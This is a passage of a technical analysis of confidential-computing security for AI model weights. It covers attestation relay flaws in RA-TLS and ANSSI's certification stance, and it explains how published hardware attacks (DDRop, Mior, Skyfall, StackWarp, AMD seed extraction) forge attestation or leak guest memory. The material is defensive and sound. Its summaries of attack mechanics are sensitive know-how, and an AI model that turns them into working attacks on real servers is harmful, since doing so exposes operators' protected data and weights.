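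4. Every check succeeds, and the client sends its data to the attacker.

The attestation report proves that a real CVM created the key pair, but the report isn't bound to the keys that encrypt this conversation. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable to this flaw on both SEV-SNP and TDX. The attacker must first extract the private key, for example through physical access or a side channel, so the attack is much harder than just redirecting traffic.

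Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection during the handshake, and all were open to relay attacks. Three tied the report to the secret that the two sides first agree on, but none tied it to the keys derived from that secret to encrypt the traffic. Trail of Bits had not found the relay problem in its audit of WhatsApp's system.

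Neither protocol flaw depends on the size of the guest, so a tiny enclave using the same protocol would have the same weakness. But size can affect how easily an attacker steals the private key, which Sardar (2026) notes could leak through a flaw in the code. In an ordinary CVM, the kernel and any service with administrator rights can read that key. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) propose protecting the key with an SVSM, the small module at the guest's most privileged level.

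Sardar recommends sending the report after the handshake, when the software can tie it to the final traffic keys. The client must then hold back anything secret until it has checked the report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a research system that adds this delay to existing programs without changing them.

Developers have been slow to fix the problem. The researchers first told a vendor about it in October 2025. In September 2026, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, still described Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* listed a critical relay flaw in older versions of Contrast.

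Diversion needs a different defence, because the other machine may be running a genuine copy of the software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation owns the machine, on the grounds that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. A weights owner could also give its key server a list of the processors it uses, but this wouldn't stop an attacker who used a hardware flaw to forge a report from a listed processor.

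### ANSSI's position on certification

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which independent laboratories test security products against published requirements. ANSSI has certified several TEEs under the scheme, but none of them could prove to a remote party what code it was running. As of October 2025, the scheme had no set of requirements for that ability, and SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP had not been evaluated under it. Buyers therefore had to rely on the manufacturers' documents and on researchers who look for flaws.

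ANSSI considers confidential computing useful as an extra layer of defence. It recommends turning on CVMs where they are available, even without attestation, because they make it harder for other customers or a curious administrator to read memory. But it concludes that the technology is "not secure enough" against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. Customers who fear such attacks should choose a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a place they control.

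This advice is stricter than the threat model of SEV-SNP and TDX, which assumes that the host is hostile. ANSSI bases it on ten years of published attacks and on the difficulty of checking all the code. Both problems affect enclaves as well as CVMs. ANSSI also warns that customers lose most of the benefit if they run the provider's management agents in the guest or rely on the provider's key service, because they then have to trust the provider's whole environment.

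ANSSI wants providers to publish the source code of their firmware and virtual TPMs, measure every stage up to the applications, and let customers either customise these components or rebuild them and get the same hash.

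## Whether hardware attacks make software size secondary

Every design described so far relies on the processor to keep the host out. If an attacker can get past the processor, the secrets are exposed whether the guest contains 9,000 lines of code or 2 million. Attackers tend to take the easiest route, so a company could spend a year shrinking its guest and gain little if someone can bypass the processor's protection with a device built from $159 of parts.

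This objection is mostly right about attackers who control the server and mostly wrong about those who can only send it requests. Suppose an attacker has a chance q of breaking the hardware and an independent chance s of breaking the guest's software. The attacker gets the secret with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)

Cutting the software risk from s to s′ lowers P by (1 − q)(s − s′). In the earlier example, removing services from the guest reduced a hostile host's chance of success from about 11% to 8%. If that host also has a 50% chance of breaking the hardware, its total chance of success falls only from 56% to 54%. For an attacker who can't attack the hardware, q is zero and the smaller guest lowers P by the full s − s′.

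### Four attacks that need no flaw in the guest

In 2026, researchers published four attacks that work even if the guest's software has no bugs. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small circuit board to make a server's memory discard data. *Mior* (2026) describes how a hostile host can misdirect the memory traffic of AMD's Secure Processor, and *SKYFALL* describes how such a host can read data left in AMD's caches. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which an AMD chip derives its attestation keys.

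| Attack | Access needed | Platforms | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRop | Control of the host, and one brief visit to the server | TDX, SEV-SNP and current SGX servers, with DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD knew before publication; AMD has declined to fix a similar attack |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | SEV-SNP; tested on one Zen 5 chip | Security firmware dated August 12; full update for server makers planned for December |
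| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Microcode dated August 12; full update planned for November |
| Secret extraction | Control of the host, and the ability to replace its firmware | SEV-SNP on AMD's Milan chips | AMD saw no need for action |

DDRop works because the memory encryption in all three technologies keeps data secret but doesn't check that it is current. The board sits between the processor and a memory module and makes the module ignore chosen writes. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. An attacker can install the board in minutes and do the rest in software.

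On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the missing writes to take control of the protected page tables, and then did two things:

- They switched another customer's guest into debug mode, which let the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. Afterwards they restored the original settings, so the guest's attestation showed nothing unusual. TDX's optional stronger memory protection prevents this.
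- They gave a rogue guest of their own the launch measurement of a trusted one. The stronger protection does not prevent this.

The second result is worse for a company that protects model weights. Its key server would receive the expected measurement and send the key to the weights to the attacker's machine. The attacker would not need to attack the real guest, so making that guest smaller would not help.

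AMD's guests are also vulnerable to DDRop, but the researchers report forged attestation only on TDX. AMD is unlikely to offer a fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to an earlier attack, AMD stated that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

Mior gives similar results on AMD without any change to the server's memory modules. When a server starts, the Secure Processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each memory page. The researchers redirected these writes to a graphics card they controlled. According to The Hacker News, the card could return the values if the Secure Processor checked them, so startup finished without errors while part of the real table stayed uninitialized. The hypervisor could then change the table's protections.

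The researchers used this to read and alter a guest's memory, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious guest report a harmless guest's measurement. AMD's option to hide ciphertext from the host did not prevent the attack. The researchers tested only an EPYC 9135 and had to modify its BIOS, but AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable.

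Mior is at least the third attack to corrupt this table during startup. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes one that affected every AMD generation with SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes from late 2025 for another, Fabricked. Those fixes don't stop Mior, which is a separate flaw. Three successful attacks on the same step in just over a year suggest a weakness in the design rather than unrelated mistakes.

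Skyfall is more limited. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start running, part of the guest's saved state stays in the processor's cache, where the hypervisor can read it by building on an AMD flaw disclosed in July 2025. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test guest, but they had changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. In a real attack, the hypervisor would have to step through the guest's instructions until the key appeared. Removing code from the guest wouldn't prevent this, because even a tiny guest that decrypts weights has to put the key in registers.

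### When the attestation key itself leaks

Shen and Qin's attack undermines the usual remedy for hardware flaws, which is to install new firmware and have the key server reject anything older. AMD designed its attestation keys to support this. Each Milan chip contains a secret seed, and the chip hashes it repeatedly to produce a different value for each firmware version. In simplified form, the value for version v is

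kᵥ = H applied (255 − v) times to the seed

Firmware can calculate the values for versions older than its own, but not for newer ones, because a hash can't be reversed. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to pose as a patched machine.

Shen and Qin first loaded an old firmware version with a known flaw and ran their own code on the Secure Processor. The chip stopped them from reading the seed but not from altering the place where it was stored. They found two ways to use this to recover the seed, which let them sign a report for any firmware version.

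In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD calls the first step a "legacy attack" that it mitigated in 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. This is unconvincing because a hostile host can load the older, vulnerable firmware. AMD introduced versioned keys to make such a rollback visible. The first flaw is in the chip's built-in startup code, which can't be changed after manufacture, so existing Milan servers may never get a complete fix.

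Each chip has a different seed, so stealing one doesn't let the attacker imitate all AMD servers. But an attacker could buy a used Milan server, extract its seed and present the server as fully updated. A key server can block that by accepting only listed processors, and a company with valuable weights could refuse Milan chips.

### Whether removing OpenSSH would have stopped StackWarp

Some hardware attacks depend on the guest's code. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a hostile hypervisor could shift the stack pointer of an AMD guest running on the same processor core. A program uses the stack pointer to find its temporary values and the place to return to after a function. Many processors run two threads on each core, and the threads share some circuits. The hypervisor could shift the pointer by changing an undocumented setting from one thread while the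 guest ran on the other. The guest then read the wrong value or jumped to the wrong place.

The hypervisor never sees the guest's data, so it needs a program in which a wrong value is useful. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated four:

| Target | What the attacker gained | Whether a stripped AI guest has the target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | A login without the right password | No |
| sudo | Administrator rights | No |
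| An encryption library | A private RSA key, from a single faulty signature | Yes, if it signs with RSA and doesn't check the result |
| A kernel system call | The ability to run code in the kernel | Yes |

Removing OpenSSH and sudo would have blocked two of the four demonstrations. It would also have made the kernel attack harder to use. The researchers present that attack as a way for a program already running in the guest to gain extra rights, and an attacker who cannot log in may have no such program.

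The RSA attack would still be possible against an enclave-sized program, which would also need a private key to prove its identity on encrypted connections. An attacker who stole that key could carry out the relay attack on attested TLS. Careful programming helps more here than deleting services, since a library that checks each signature before sending it never releases a faulty one.

OpenSSH and sudo are also convenient for demonstrations because they are familiar and success is obvious, which may be why Heckler targets them. An attacker who wanted model weights might target a different yes-or-no decision, such as the check on a GPU's attestation report. Removing services therefore leaves fewer targets, and the remaining ones take more work to exploit, but it doesn't remove the weakness.

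AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp's severity at 3.2 out of 10 (low) on one scale and 4.6 (medium) on another. These scales give lower scores to attacks that require administrator access, which makes sense for ordinary servers but not for SEV-SNP, which is meant to stop attackers who already have that access to the host. AMD released new microcode in July 2025, and on most affected chips a key server can use attestation to require the update. Running only one thread per core also stops the attack but reduces processing capacity somewhat.

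Other attacks in this group only involve watching the guest. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* covers ways for a hypervisor to learn about a guest from its use of the cache and memory. AMD considers these attacks out of scope, so the guest's programmers must defend against them, as on SGX. Hiding a program's memory use is practical for a few thousand lines of encryption code but very difficult for a whole inference server. A small program therefore has an advantage against these attacks, even though the weakness is in the hardware.

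### The firmware beneath every TDX guest

A TDX guest also depends on Intel's TDX module. In mid-2025, Google's engineers reviewed version 1.5 of the module with Intel's help. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities in the module. One let a malicious hypervisor take over a guest completely. The other four could leak the module's confidential memory to a malicious hypervisor or guest.

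Version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, of which 8,034 define settings and tables. Much of the new code supports TD partitioning and moving a running guest between servers. Partitioning can protect secrets from a guest's kernel, but it adds code that every TDX guest has to trust, including guests that don't use partitioning.

The review also shows that a small codebase can have a very serious flaw. The module is far smaller than a Linux kernel, and both Google and Microsoft had already examined it with Intel. A flaw in it can endanger every TDX guest on servers with that version, whereas a kernel flaw endangers only the guests that run that kernel.

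Intel told the reviewers that it had fixed all five vulnerabilities, in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. The review left out side channels, the SGX enclave that signs TDX's attestation reports, and a closed-source startup check that the reviewers couldn't obtain. After the review, in November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported more than 200 new vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD products, including critical ones in TDX software.

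### SGX's own record

An SGX enclave doesn't depend on the TDX module or on AMD's Secure Processor, so Mior, Skyfall, StackWarp and Google's five findings don't apply to it. But SGX has a long record of processor leaks. In 2020, *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* sorted the known attacks into seven categories. Researchers have also read enclave data without needing a bug in the enclave's code. In 2018, they used the Foreshadow attack to read enclave memory through the processor's cache and recover an attestation key. In 2022, they used a flaw called ÆPIC Leak to read leftover enclave data through the processor's interrupt controller.

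Physical attacks have compromised SGX at least as severely as CVMs. The 2025 attack Battering RAM uses a device that costs less than $50 and works on servers with older DDR4 memory. According to Keysight (2025), it let an attacker read and change an SGX enclave's memory in plaintext, but on SEV-SNP it only allowed false attestation. The difference came from how each system encrypts memory, not from the size of the enclave's software. SGX uses one key for all enclaves, while SEV-SNP gives each guest its own.

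Intel's original SGX had better protection against this kind of attack. It encrypted memory and also checked that the contents were current, which is partly why it could protect only about 128 MB. Intel dropped that check to support much larger enclaves. An enclave big enough for a language model therefore has the same weakness that DDRop exploits in a CVM.

The number of published attacks doesn't show which technology is safer, because SGX has been available for longer and a few research groups have recently concentrated on SEV-SNP. TDX also inherits some of SGX's problems because it uses an SGX enclave to sign its reports. On balance, SGX's smaller software TCB gives no extra protection against flaws in the processor or its memory encryption, but it still protects against attacks aimed at a guest kernel, such as Heckler and BadAML.

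### How much the hardware flaws help each attacker

The danger from these attacks comes from someone who can physically access a running server and also control its host software. SecurityWeek lists cloud employees, data centre technicians, law enforcement and people who handle memory modules before delivery as possible attackers. Someone who steals a server gains little from the attacks, because the memory contents fade without power and the disks, if properly set up, hold only encrypted weights.

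Software size is secondary against an attacker with physical access to the servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October on TEE.fail, an attack that uses under $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated servers. The researchers then used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI workloads without it. RAND's SL4 requires the TEE that holds the weights to resist physical attack. None of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP now meets that requirement by itself, so the weights' owner also has to control who can enter the building and where the servers come from.

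A malicious provider controls the hypervisor, the BIOS and the building, so it can attempt every attack described here. It may also know about a flaw before the vendor has a fix. AMD needed 16 weeks to release microcode for StackWarp after the researchers reported it. During that time, outsiders could not have detected an attack by checking firmware versions. Signal reduces this risk by splitting each secret among three kinds of hardware, but a server running a model needs the weights in readable form. Removing code from the guest is at best a minor defence against a provider determined to steal the weights.

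A single dishonest administrator is a weaker attacker than the whole company, because they might control the hypervisor but have no access to the BIOS or the server room. Without that access, none of these published attacks should work on updated hardware. The administrator would need a new hardware flaw or a mistake in the guest, so hardening the guest is still worthwhile.

A remote intruder who can only send prompts can't use any of these hardware attacks directly. For this attacker, the inference server and the rest of the reachable software account for nearly all the risk. There are two ways in which hardware flaws could still matter:

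- The intruder could rent a virtual machine on the same server and break out of it, as researchers did in November with the KVM flaw CVE-2026-99312. Control of the hypervisor would then be enough for Skyfall or StackWarp on an unpatched machine.
- An intruder who has taken over one program in the guest may be able to read another's data through the processor. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three flaws of this kind.

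The Turin flaws weaken the separation between programs, such as a video decoder and the program that holds the weights. Google can't fix the problem alone because its customers have to patch the guest operating system and then stop and restart the virtual machine. Customers with CVMs also have to approve a new image.
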